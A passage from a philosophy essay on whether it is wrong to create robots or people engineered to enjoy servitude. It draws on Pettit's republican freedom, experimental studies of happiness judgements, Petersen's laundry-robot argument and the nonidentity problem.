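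Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that we'd expect to change under better ones. The engineered being's love of service doesn't meet the last condition, because we have stipulated that it would persist under better conditions. Her warning still applies, though. The being may simply like housework, and nobody should dismiss that just because a human in its place would be pretending. If any of its desires is worrying, it is more likely the wish to have no say in its own life.

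### Open doors and kindly masters

An argument in Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) counts against Fitzhugh's claim that slaves were free because they had no cares. Berlin argued that if being free meant being able to do what one wants, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting whatever he refused to give them. He thought this would only make them *feel* free. Berlin later admitted that his own first definition of liberty had invited the same problem, and he revised it so that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to take them.

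On Berlin's account, a being's freedom depends on which doors are open to it, not on what it wants. So it makes no difference that his tyrant removes desires people already have and the workshop did not. If the householder may lock the being in, it is unfree from the first evening, however little it wants to go out. The servants that Bales imagines can leave whenever they like, so they are free in that respect. Someone might reply that a door is closed to a being that can't want to go through it, but nothing would stop the being if it tried, so that reply needs a theory of autonomy.

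Philip Pettit thinks that people aren't free if somebody else can take away their options at will. He told Persuasion that the Romans, for whom being free meant having no master, illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The master may never interfere, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the Latin word for this relationship as *dominatio*. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes his modern example, Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband denies her nothing but has great power over her.

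Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. Sparrow uses this definition to argue that humans would be unfree under a benevolent superintelligent machine, in the same way that pets with kind owners are still pets.

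On this account, the being on the doorstep becomes unfree when the householder agrees to own it, even if the householder never gives it an order. Its happiness doesn't change this, and neither does its begging, because Pettit doesn't think that consenting to someone's unchecked power makes that power less arbitrary.

It can matter that someone could interfere with a being, even if they don't and the being doesn't mind. One reason, as with the house-elves, is that their kindness may not last. Douglass's mistress in Baltimore, Sophia Auld, had never had a slave before. She was warm to him at first and began teaching him the alphabet. Within a few years she flew into a rage when she saw him with a newspaper, and Douglass blamed the power she had over him. A householder could change in the same way.

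Another answer is that living at someone's mercy is exhausting, because one has to guess their moods and flatter them. This is true for most people, but the engineered being might enjoy guessing moods. Pettit tests for domination by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. As Sparrow explains, this test assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships. A workshop could build a being that happily meets the gaze of an owner who has the power to do anything to it, so the test would fail in the very case where we need it. A republican can still say that the being has the status of a slave, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks that status matters only because of its effects on how people live and feel.

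If the servant has no owner, can leave, and could live well elsewhere, the householder doesn't dominate it, and Pettit's objection to the household no longer applies. In the 2026 paper, Pettit discusses a critic who thinks republicans should oppose subordination, or inferiority, instead of domination. The critic's objection might still apply to a servant who is free to leave but whom everyone, including the servant, treats as an inferior.

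The workshop is a harder case for Pettit. Designing the being's desires doesn't count as dominating it, because before the being was finished there was nobody whose choices the workshop could interfere with. If the workshop can still rewrite those desires after delivery, it does dominate the being, however kind the householder is. If it gives up that power on delivery, any remaining objection has to be about what it did before the being could choose anything.

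## Experiments on whether people accept a happy victim

We have stipulated that the being on the doorstep is content, but people told that a servant is happy may not picture a happy one, and the history of slavery has given them good reasons for suspicion. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied how people respond to such stipulations. None of the experiments below involved an engineered servant, and most involved people who do wrong and enjoy it, so we should be careful when applying the results to a contented victim.

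### Happy wrongdoers

In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips, Nyholm and Liao gave 182 undergraduates a short description of a doctor named Richard, who worked in a Red Cross field hospital in one version and a Nazi death camp in the other. In both versions, he sometimes enjoyed the work, found it upsetting just as often, and felt fulfilled when he thought about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi.

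Two further studies give some reason to doubt that the students guessed the Nazi felt worse than described. In one, 71 students read the same story about a gay man with a religious upbringing who occasionally feels guilty about his new relationship. Those who thought his lifestyle immoral rated him less happy than the others did (3.83 against 5.02), but not significantly more distressed. In the other, 115 people read about Mark, who is never satisfied and often distressed. They rated him happier if he volunteered in African clinics than if he went from nightclub to nightclub (2.68 against 1.63), but equally unhappy in both cases. If people were imagining hidden misery, we would expect them to rate the nightclub version of Mark as more unhappy too.

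The last study was about Sarah, a cheerful nurse who either gives sick children medicine or tries to poison them with pesticide. In some versions she is wrong about the effects, and the medicine makes the children sicker or the pesticide helps them. People rated Sarah happier when she thought she was helping (6.67 against 5.38), and what actually happened to the children made no difference. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao suggest that people ordinarily understand happiness as feeling good *when one ought to*. Someone with this concept could believe everything we stipulate about the servant's feelings and still deny that it is happy, on the grounds that it shouldn't be glad about its position. This objection is close to Bales's idea that joy is an unfitting response to lost autonomy.

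But the servant isn't poisoning anybody. If its life is bad, that is because of what other people have done to it. Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, in *True Happiness* (2017), ran an experiment that comes a little closer to this case. They asked 400 American adults about people whose lives were morally good or bad (caring for sick children, for example, or harming them), or good or bad in other ways (having a very comfortable job or a terrible one, being rich or very poor). Some participants learned nothing about how these people felt. Others read that they felt good, rarely felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. The average happiness ratings were:

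| Life | Feelings not mentioned | Contentment stated |
|---|---|---|
| Morally good | 4.65 | 6.29 |
| Morally bad | 2.20 | 4.93 |
| Good in other ways | 5.76 | 6.49 |
| Bad in other ways | 2.57 | 6.20 |

People assumed that someone with a terrible job was unhappy, but they believed it when the story described the person as happy. The small gap that remained between lives that were good and bad in non-moral ways was not statistically significant. For the person living it, servitude seems more like a terrible job than like harming children. If readers see it that way, a plain statement that the servant is content should convince most of them, and any remaining discomfort would need another explanation.

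Still, a job can be terrible without being anyone's fault. A slave's situation is morally bad even though the slave has done nothing wrong, and the table has no row for such cases.

### Who doubted the stories

For another experiment in *True Happiness*, Phillips and colleagues recruited nearly 600 people, about half of them through academic mailing lists, including specialists in happiness. Some participants read a good and a bad version of the same character, whose feelings were described identically in both. They rated the good version happier, at 6.48 against 5.63, and the specialists did too. In a separate experiment, people rated immoral characters less happy than moral ones but thought both felt equally good. Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

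In a draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalyzed these data and found that 67 percent of participants gave both versions the same rating. If so, the average gap of 0.85 points came entirely from the other third, whose ratings must have differed by about 2.6 points on average. Most participants therefore accepted that a bad person could be just as happy as a good one, and a minority strongly disagreed.

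Many in that minority seem to have doubted the story. One character, Garrett, abuses his niece, and participants wrote that he must be secretly unhappy or deluding himself. By Phillips and colleagues' count, about 48 percent of people's explanations for their differing ratings were that the two versions *felt* different, although the descriptions matched. Only about 22 percent were that morality itself mattered. The researchers had also excluded 95 of the 279 people who read both versions, because they answered at least one question about the characters' feelings wrongly. Some were probably careless, but others may have refused to believe what they read.

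How immoral a character was doesn't explain how many participants doubted the character's happiness. Kneer and Haybron found that over three quarters of participants accepted that a nurse who fatally poisons children was content, but only about 60 percent accepted it of a school janitor who steals from students to buy alcohol. People know what alcoholics' lives tend to be like, and several participants said that the janitor couldn't really be happy because he drank. People seem to resist a stipulation most when they already have a familiar story about the misery underneath. Almost everybody has such a story about a person who begs a stranger to own them, so people will probably also doubt that the being on the doorstep is happy. The comments about the janitor therefore support the first kind of discrimination error, in which people read hidden suffering into the servant.

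The doubts mostly went away when Kneer and Haybron wrote stories in which a happy wrongdoer was easier to believe in. One contrasted Bernard, a doctor in the American South of the early 1800s, with Simon, a plantation owner who pays little attention to his slaves' suffering and sleeps well at night. Another contrasted a medieval trader with a warrior who tortured outsiders. Of 164 participants, about four in five rated the good man and the bad man equally happy. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* used the same two stories and one about a businessman. Roughly three quarters of its 283 participants also thought the bad man was *doing* just as well as the good one, but few thought he led an equally good *life*.

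There are slaves in Simon's story, living in harsh conditions, but the participants only had to say how happy Simon was. (A version with a contented slave would have been easy to add.)

Prinzing and Fredrickson (2022), in *No Peace for the Wicked*, explain the doubts differently. They think people expect immorality to disturb a person's inner harmony. In a summary of their work for the Cognitive Science Society, they report that people rated bad characters less happy than good ones when the story didn't say whether the characters had inner harmony. The difference disappeared when people were told explicitly that the characters were at peace with themselves. So people can accept a surprising stipulation if it rules out what they doubt. They may be much more willing to accept that the engineered servant is happy if they are also told that nothing in it wants anything else.

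People who accept that the servant is content would probably not think it very badly off. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found that people's judgements about whether someone is "happy", is "doing well" or has a "good life" all depend far more on the person's inner states than on outer conditions. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2022) likewise found that ordinary people give happiness more weight in a person's well-being than satisfied desires or objective conditions. Even if ordinary people are wrong about well-being, as philosophers can argue, a judgement about how the servant's life is going is unlikely to be the main reason why someone who fully believes it is content remains disturbed. A judgement about the workshop or the householder is a more plausible reason.

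### Whose wish it is

Someone can also accept that the servant feels content but deny that its wish to serve is really its own. In three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see a person's "true self", who they are deep down, in behaviour they thought good than in behaviour they thought bad. When a bad man reforms, people tend to say that his real self has come out, and they are less inclined to say this when a good man goes bad. These judgements depend on the observer's own values. Asked about a man who was attracted to men but believed that this was wrong, liberals were more likely to place his true self in the attraction and conservatives in the belief.

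Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), repeated the first two studies and found the same pattern, but weaker. *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, compares the results using partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in people's answers an effect accounts for. When people had to choose between fixed answers, the effect size was 0.39 in the original and 0.20 in the replication. Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) had accepted the plan before the data existed, so the researchers had little room to fit their analysis to the results. Lee and Feldman also found that people link behaviour to the true self somewhat more when it follows social norms, but the correlations were small, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

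If people treat the servant in the same way, a reader who thinks it bad to want an owner will tend to believe that, deep down, the servant doesn't want one. But many people think helping others is good, so the same reader might attribute the servant's kindness to its true self and its wish for an owner to the workshop, although the workshop designed both. A reader who then inferred that the servant secretly longs for freedom would be making the first kind of error, because we have stipulated that it has no contrary desire.

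This also creates a problem for one argument about autonomy. If people's reason for saying that the wish isn't the servant's own is that they think it is bad, they can't then use the lack of autonomy as evidence that it is bad. To avoid this circularity, someone who thinks that the servant lacks autonomy needs a test of which desires are a person's own that doesn't depend on judging which desires are good.

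Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2015) connect beliefs about the true self with judgements about happiness. Perhaps some people deny the Nazi doctor is happy because they think his real self couldn't enjoy such work. This explanation fits people who change or feel torn, because they have two candidates for the real self. The engineered servant has wanted the same thing since it was made, so nothing in its history suggests a second self.

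*Adaptive Preferences* reports the experiment most like the case of a happy slave, a survey about a woman who puts up with domestic violence. Participants often thought that she had adapted to her situation, and they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Moving the story to a different culture made no difference, though participants' gender and politics did. These results give only limited support to a defender of engineered servants. Some participants also tended to blame the woman for what happened to her, and someone can believe that she freely accepts her situation and still think that her abuser does something terrible.

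### Wrongs without victims

In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy gave about thirty students stories designed to be offensive but harmless. The best known is about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once while travelling. They use contraception, and neither is harmed. At first, 80 percent of the students said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for instance by pointing out that there would be no pregnancy. By the end, only 32 percent said it was OK, and many of the others admitted that they couldn't explain why they wouldn't approve. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

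If people respond to the happy slave as these students did, their disapproval doesn't rest on a mistaken belief about suffering, but it could still be the second kind of discrimination error, in which people apply a rule where the reasons for it don't hold. There are good reasons for a rule against incest, and the story removes the obvious ones. But people can also be right without being able to say why. McMahan can't explain what is wrong with creating people who drop dead at fifty with healthy organs, and that doesn't prove that nothing is wrong with it. A debunker has to show that there is no reason for the disapproval, not just that people can't readily give one.

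Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) think most of the students had reasons all along. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, they asked participants whether they believed the siblings would come to no harm, and many didn't. Saying "but nobody was hurt" doesn't answer someone who thinks this is false. After the researchers set aside everyone who had a supporting reason, 14 people were left, and three of those disapproved, according to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university course notes. Fourteen people are too few to show that dumbfounding never happens, but the study does show that researchers can't assume people accept a story just because they have read it.

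The doubters might also have had a better objection, that Julie and Mark were wrong to take the risk and were lucky that things turned out well. Similarly, a workshop that makes a person without knowing whether that person will be content gambles with their life, even if we stipulate that they turn out content. Anyone who objects for this reason has understood the story and isn't imagining any suffering.

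People also ignore the terms of thought experiments that involve no wrongdoing. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked, and expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. When Dan Weijers asked people for their reasons in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), some who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Felipe De Brigard (2010) instead told students that they were *already* in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Given no details about their real lives, 46 percent preferred to stay. If people cared about reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left, so the usual refusal seems to come partly from a preference for the life one already has.

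This makes "Would you want to be that servant?" a poor test of whether the servant is badly off. Readers would have to give up their own plans, but that reason for refusing doesn't apply to the servant, who never had other plans. The servant might find the prospect of a reader's life just as unappealing. A reader who concludes from their own refusal that the servant's life must be bad is making the second kind of error.

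### Which comes first, harm or wrong

In 2014, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward offered a different account of supposedly harmless wrongs. They argued that people understand a wrong as something one party does to another, and so automatically look for a victim when they judge an act wrong. In five studies, people saw victims in acts the researchers had picked for having none, and thinking about such acts led people to perceive more suffering. Schein and Gray's *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017) describes a loop in which seeing harm makes an act seem immoral, and that judgment in turn makes people see harm.

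The debunking argument depends heavily on the direction of causation. If a reader thinks making the servant was wrong because they imagine it suffers, showing them that it doesn't should change their mind. But if they imagine suffering because they already think making it was wrong, correcting the mistake won't remove the cause of their judgement. We can't tell from the comments about Garrett and the janitor which happened, because people may write down a reason they thought of only after judging.

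Haidt and Bjorklund found some evidence that judgement comes before reasons. When they gave people a second mental task at the same time, people became more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements. This suggests that finding reasons takes effort that judging doesn't. It doesn't rule out the claim by Gray and his colleagues that people have a very quick impression of harm.

Researchers also disagree about whether people respond mainly to harm. Kürthy and Sousa argue that a harmful act seems wrong when people see it as unjust. A dentist, for example, can hurt a patient without doing anything unjust. If they are right, readers who have no doubts about the servant's happiness may keep much of their objection to the householder, because a contented servant can still get less than its fair share.

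People may find it easier to say what is wrong with a householder who wants a happy slave than what is wrong with the arrangement itself. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgement about a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying a judgement about the act. An act that hurts nobody can still reveal a lot about whoever wanted to do it.

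A direct experiment on the engineered servant could separate many of these explanations. Participants would read about the being on the doorstep. One group would learn nothing about its feelings, another that it is happy, and a third that it is happy and has no contrary desire. They would then say whether they believe it is content, how well its life is going, whether the workshop did wrong by making it, and whether the householder would do wrong by keeping it. If condemnation fell as belief in its contentment rose, imagined suffering would be a large part of the reaction. If people believed it was content but condemned the workshop as much as those told nothing about its feelings, imagined suffering couldn't explain the condemnation.

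## The person engineered to love laundry

Anyone who believes that an engineered servant is content, and still condemns its makers, needs a reason that doesn't depend on its suffering. Petersen argued in 2007 and 2011 that such reasons are surprisingly hard to find. His usual example is a robot that loves doing laundry.

Petersen hadn't expected to defend such servants, but his research on intelligence led him to this view. Many philosophers now understand intelligence as the ability to adapt in pursuit of goals, whatever the goals are. A robot could therefore be as clever as a human and find the smell of clean clothes as rewarding as humans find sex. That may seem a strange thing to enjoy, but many humans enjoy tea, which is dried leaves boiled in water.

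### Deltas and robots

In the 2007 paper, Petersen answers an objection that he says comes up whenever people discuss the subject. The rulers of *Brave New World* breed and raise the Deltas to embrace menial work, and most readers find this repulsive. The objector argues that if it's wrong to engineer humans to want servitude, it's also wrong to engineer robots to want it.

The objector must show both that engineering the humans is wrong and that the robots are like them in whatever way makes it wrong. Petersen shares the feeling about the humans, but he thinks no ethical theory supports both claims. Either the theory can't explain why engineering humans is wrong, or its explanation doesn't apply to robots. He argues this for the theories of Kant, Aristotle and Mill in turn.

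Kantians care above all about respect for beings that can govern themselves. If someone who was engineered to love laundry can govern their own life, we respect them by letting them do laundry. Petersen adds that they aren't a mere means, because they pursue their own ends while serving ours. If they can't govern their own life, then on Kant's view we wrong them no more than we wrong a washing machine. But this dilemma is about what we may do with the launderer once it exists. Our horror at the Deltas is largely at how they are bred, and a Kantian could agree that we should let a Delta work while condemning whoever made it. Pruss, for instance, objects that someone who designs a person's basic purposes controls that person. If he is right, his objection counts equally against making Deltas and making robots, so neither half of Petersen's strategy would answer it.

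Aristotelians can explain why breeding Deltas is wrong. Humans have a characteristic way of living well, and the breeders have engineered the Deltas away from it. But Petersen thinks this explanation fails for robots, because they have no natural way of living. A laundry robot's function is whatever its designers gave it, so it would flourish by doing laundry.

The breeding may instead wrong the parents, who hoped for a child with wider interests. But this wouldn't apply to Deltas, who are grown in bottles, or to robots, because neither have parents.

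The remaining complaint, which Petersen takes most seriously, is that engineered servants lead unfulfilling lives. He associates it with Mill, but thinks the best Kantian and Aristotelian objections are much the same, since all three amount to the claim that somebody could have had a better life. A Kantian might say that a life spent on laundry is less autonomous than one spent on friendship and the search for wisdom, and an Aristotelian might say that it leaves out the higher human ends.

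Petersen says he can't think of any other explanation. That is more a challenge to his opponents than a proof, since we can be confident that something is wrong before anyone has explained why. The challenge is still reasonable, because people who feel strongly about the Deltas ought to be able to say something about what they are reacting to.

### The Person-o-Matic

In 2011, Petersen approached the question by starting with cases that almost everyone accepts. He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to nearly any specification at the push of a button. It can build robots from metal and plastic, or synthesise human-like DNA and grow the result in an artificial womb. He asks which buttons we may press.

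The first button combines a couple's DNA and produces a baby like one they might have had anyway. It's hard to say why this would be worse than IVF with a surrogate mother, though people may find it distasteful. Petersen suspects that "unnatural" here just means new, and quotes Douglas Adams's joke that anything invented after you turn thirty-five is against the natural order of things. Another button makes a robot with interests very like ours. It differs from the baby only in its material, which Petersen doesn't think matters morally.

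The next row of buttons makes enhanced people. They might dislike tobacco, enjoy green vegetables, or take unusual pleasure in sculpture or mathematics. Parents work hard to raise children with such tastes, and we generally praise them for it. Suppose we then press a button for someone who very strongly wants to find a cure for cancer. Petersen points out that this person is arguably already our willing servant, although few people would find that disturbing.

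The next button is for a person who likes nothing better than making other people happy. The last buttons narrow this down, first to people who want to make humans happy, then to nannies, drivers, sewer workers and launderers.

Someone might object that the Person-o-Matic robs people of their freedom by choosing their desires for them. Petersen replies by imagining that, after hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has produced humans who dislike tobacco and are born with a strong desire to do art or science. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. If the Person-o-Matic then made a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them, calling the evolved person free and the copy unfree would make freedom depend on how someone came into existence, even when the two are otherwise exactly the same.

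Petersen makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Steve Torrance, who has argued that a being whose purposes come from an outside designer lacks the kind of purpose that personhood requires. On that view, Petersen says, we wouldn't be persons if God turned out to have designed us, but our moral standing surely doesn't depend on whether creationism is false.

This argument is very persuasive about standing. We owe the copy whatever we owe the evolved person. It is less conclusive about freedom, because some philosophers think that whether a desire is your own depends partly on how you came to have it, and they would accept the result that Petersen finds odd. It also doesn't show that making the copy is permissible. Two people can have identical scars, one from falling off a bicycle and the other from an attack. The scars deserve the same treatment, although only the second is evidence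 of a wrong.

Duplicates can also help us investigate the reaction. The brownie of British folklore was a poor test of whether we object to a house-elf's having a maker, because it differs from the elf in other ways. A launderer that evolved and one made by the machine could be identical except for their origin. If the evolved launderer bothered us just as much, we could conclude that having a maker isn't what disturbs us. If it bothered us much less, we would have reason to think that we object mainly to the other launderer's having been made.

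The step from general to specific helpfulness deserves more attention than Petersen gives it. A person who wants everyone to be happy would help another artificial person as readily as a human, but one who wants only humans to be happy favours the people who own the machine. We'd think badly of a parent who raised a child to care about the happiness of only one race. So someone could approve of every earlier button and have a principled reason to reject this one. Petersen could answer that a launderer needn't favour anyone, because it might love clean clothes without caring whose they are.

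IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published a reconstruction of the argument. Its first premise is that satisfying a person's deepest desires isn't wrong, other things being equal. It adds that we could create an artificial person whose deepest desire was to serve us, and give it the chance to do so. It concludes that creating such a person isn't wrong. This version shows another gap in the argument, because the first premise is about satisfying a desire that someone already has, while the conclusion is about giving them the desire. The same problem arose with Adams's animal, whose wish to be eaten was a reason to order the steak but not to breed the animal.

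Petersen treats flesh and metal alike at every step of his 2011 argument, so it also covers flesh-and-blood Deltas, as long as nobody gives them electric shocks as babies. Aristotelians who think that humans have a natural way of living well would refuse to have the machine make such people. But Petersen mentions that a person the machine builds from scratch might not count as human, since being human may require a certain evolutionary history.

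### Socrates and the laundry

John Stuart Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings were worth much more than those of mere sensation. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. A launderer who is delighted with every clean shirt might be a satisfied fool in Mill's sense.

The worry about low pleasures doesn't apply to all engineered servants, since someone could design a person who longs to paint, prove theorems or look after children for us. In the launderer's case, Petersen asks what makes a pleasure low. Being engineered can't make it low, because then philosophy would be a low pleasure for a person designed to love it as Socrates did.

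Mill's test was to ask people who have experienced both pleasures which they prefer. A launderer might see a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer laundry, which would make laundry its higher pleasure. Mill actually relied on the majority of such judges, but Petersen thinks this makes matters worse. If 60 out of 100 people who know both prefer Shakespeare, pressing the laundry button 21 times could reverse the result. Once the 21 new people had seen *King Lear* and still preferred laundry, laundry would win by 61 votes to 60.

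Mill could reply that the judges must be capable of appreciating both pleasures. He thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. A launderer who can't follow *King Lear* because he is thinking about laundry hasn't really compared the two. But one who follows the play, is moved by it, and still prefers laundry seems to be a good judge. Whether Mill's reply works therefore depends on which kind of launderer the machine makes.

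The launderer could enjoy both laundry and art. Humans usually want food and rest before they want poetry, and Petersen imagines a launderer that similarly satisfies its desire to wash before turning to Shakespeare or Mahler for a while.

Petersen then considers the least attractive case, in which the launderer works cheerfully in a large 24-hour laundry all its life and never experiences anything higher. He assumes for the sake of argument that this life is less fulfilling than a sculptor's, and asks who would be wronged if we pressed the button.

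### Replacing a sculptor, adding a launderer

Petersen argues that the launderer can't be the one we wronged. It didn't exist before it had its desires, so we took nothing away from it. If we had pressed the sculptor button instead, we would have made somebody else. Someone might object that the robot's body could have become either one, but Petersen replies that if the body is already the person, then taking apart an unprogrammed body would harm someone.

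This is the nonidentity problem, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers. A life stops being worth living at 0. The sculptor's life would be worth 80 and the launderer's 50. Ten people already exist, each with a life worth 70, and neither newcomer would affect them.

If we rewrote an existing sculptor's desires to make them a launderer, that person would lose 30 units of welfare. Petersen has always agreed that this would be wrong. If we make a launderer *instead of* a sculptor, the world also has 30 fewer units of welfare, but nobody has lost them. He thinks it plausible that this could still be wrong, because an act can be wrong for producing less welfare than an alternative even if it harms no particular person. If we make a launderer *as well as* a sculptor, we add a life worth 50 and take nothing from anyone.

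Philosophers have proposed several ways to rank these outcomes. We can add up everyone's welfare, take the average, or subtract a critical level, here 60, from each person's welfare before adding, so that a life below 60 counts as a loss.

| Who we make | Total | Average | Total above critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | 70.0 | 100 |
| Sculptor | 780 | 70.9 | 120 |
| Launderer | 750 | 68.2 | 90 |
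| Both | 830 | 69.2 | 110 |

All three methods rank the sculptor above the launderer when we can make only one, but they differ on whether to add the launderer. Making both is best by the total method, so it would be a mistake not to press the laundry button. That is a much stronger claim than Petersen's, which is only that we *may* press it. Under the other two methods, adding the launderer makes things worse.

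But both of those methods are hard to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out, averaging would forbid having a very happy child if everybody else were even happier. Critical levels can lead us to prefer misery. Ten launderers at 50 would count as a loss of 100, and one wretched person at −20 as a loss of only 80, so we ought to create the wretched person instead.

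Petersen has more down-to-earth reasons for thinking that adding the launderer is permissible. If adding a life were wrong whenever better lives were possible, the world would get a little worse each time a dolphin was born, since dolphins have only the lowest pleasures. It would also follow that only people who could expect to have the most fulfilled children should become parents, and that humans would have to stop reproducing if the Person-o-Matic could make people with higher pleasures than ours.

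But Petersen admits that accepting the launderer raises problems too, because it is the most controversial step towards what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If we start with ten people at a welfare level of 80, adding ten people at 10 doesn't seem to make things worse, because their lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything. Having twenty people at 46 seems better still, since the total rises from 900 to 920 and everyone is equal. We have gone from ten excellent lives to twenty mediocre ones without any step that looked like a loss. If we keep going, we end with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and seem forced to say that it's better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

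So it is hard either to accept or to deny that it is permissible to add a satisfied fool to the world. Petersen concludes that the dispute about robot servants is a dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. He writes that "what stumps Parfit stumps me" and doesn't claim to have settled it.

Even if we accept the launderer, the distinction between replacing and adding limits what a workshop may do. Suppose it could, at no extra cost, give the launderer a love of Mahler that would raise the value of its life from 50 to 65. The workshop would be choosing between two possible launderers, and the reasoning that favours the sculptor implies that it should make the one with the better life. It therefore couldn't defend making a needlessly narrow servant by saying that a narrow life is better than none.

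Population ethics decides the matter only if the complaint is that the launderer's life could have been better. But many people object that somebody made a person *for* laundry, and they might still object if the launderer's life were worth 80.

### The slave child

In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that counts strongly against the thought that nobody is wronged. A couple signs a binding contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, for $50,000. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, adds that the couple wants the money for a yacht and that the master is fairly enlightened. The child's life is worth living, and he doesn't wish he had never been born. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived a different child or none.

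Kavka called what the couple did outrageous, and nearly everyone agrees. Petersen raises the same difficulty with a fairy tale. The miller's daughter promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin, but without the promise she would never have married the king, and that child would never have existed. Petersen grants that it's counterintuitive to say she did nothing wrong, and suggests that such acts can be wrong because they produce less well-being than the alternatives.

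That answer won't work if Kavka's couple would otherwise have stayed childless. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, note that the slave child's existence may even modestly benefit others. If the child's life contains 20 units of wellbeing and everybody else gains 5 in total, the contract has added 25 units to the world and harmed nobody. Petersen's defence of adding a launderer to the world therefore seems to justify conceiving a slave child to pay for a yacht as well.

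A few philosophers accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin thinks the couple do nothing wrong and tries to debunk our outrage. He argues that when someone is badly off because of what another person did, that person has normally made them worse off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that this isn't so here. The encyclopedia replies that people who have studied these cases for years have the distinction clearly in mind and still think such choices are wrong. Boonin's explanation would be more convincing if the feeling faded with practice, though people could keep misapplying a rule even after a lot of practice.

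Petersen has a better reply. Kavka's child has a master who can force him to work, which Petersen counts as slavery. The couple have therefore knowingly arranged for somebody to wrong their child. The workshop that makes a launderer has not done this if the launderer can quit. But this reply depends on the launderer being treated well. Petersen can't defend the workshop just by saying that the launderer would otherwise never have existed, because the couple could say the same about their child.

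Other philosophers explain the outrage by appealing to rights. James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell someone a ticket because of their race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved the person's life, but it still wronged them. Similarly, the slave child may have a right not to be born into slavery, even if his life is worth living. Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive would waive such a right, just as an unconscious patient would agree to lose an arm if that were the only way to save their life. Hurley and Weinberg think being glad of a result is different from having consented to it. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman's face without asking has wronged her, even if she likes her new face very much.

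However, a right not to be born a slave may imply that too many people did wrong. Enslaved parents in the American South knew that their children would be slaves, and few of us think they did wrong by having them. An account based on exploitation handles this case better, because the couple with the yacht take unfair advantage of their child and enslaved parents don't.

It is harder to say whether the workshop exploits the launderer. The workshop makes money from creating the launderer, but fertility clinics also make money from creating people. The launderer gets what it wants most, and it may ask for very little else because the workshop designed it that way. Giving a being less can be fair if it needs less than others, but if somebody designed it to ask for less than it is due, we can't use its modest demands as evidence that the bargain is fair.

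Kavka proposed extending Kant's rule to forbid treating rational beings, *or their creation*, merely as a means. This version is harder for Petersen to answer than the original. He can say that the launderer pursues its own ends while it works, but when somebody presses the button to create it, it doesn't yet exist and has no ends to respect. However, a strict reading of the rule would also condemn parents who have a second child purely to keep the first one company. Most of us would want to know whether they went on to love the child for its own sake before judging them.

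### Conditions of existence

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner with Ana and Vijay, whose son has lived happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, his parents decide they would rather have a boat, so they kill him painlessly. The parents argue that he has nothing to resent, because they wouldn't have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen.

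Schwitzgebel returned to the case in 2025, this time with parents who plan the killing before they have the child. He also discusses Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which children grow up fairly happily and are killed for their organs as young adults. Some of them accept this when they learn of it. They would presumably rather have lived than not, but organ farming is still monstrous. Schwitzgebel suggests that creating happy slaves who would otherwise not exist would also be wrong, though perhaps less so.

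Like McMahan's people whom doctors kill at fifty, these children have a claim not to be killed, even though they would otherwise never have lived. The launderer's case is different because nobody kills him. We could try to make the cases more alike by supposing that the boy's parents had engineered him to want to die at nine. He would then be like Adams's animal, which Petersen also thinks it is probably wrong to make. Or we could remove the killing and suppose that the parents had a child on condition that he would spend his life contentedly doing their laundry. Many people would still object, but whether they are right to is the original dispute.

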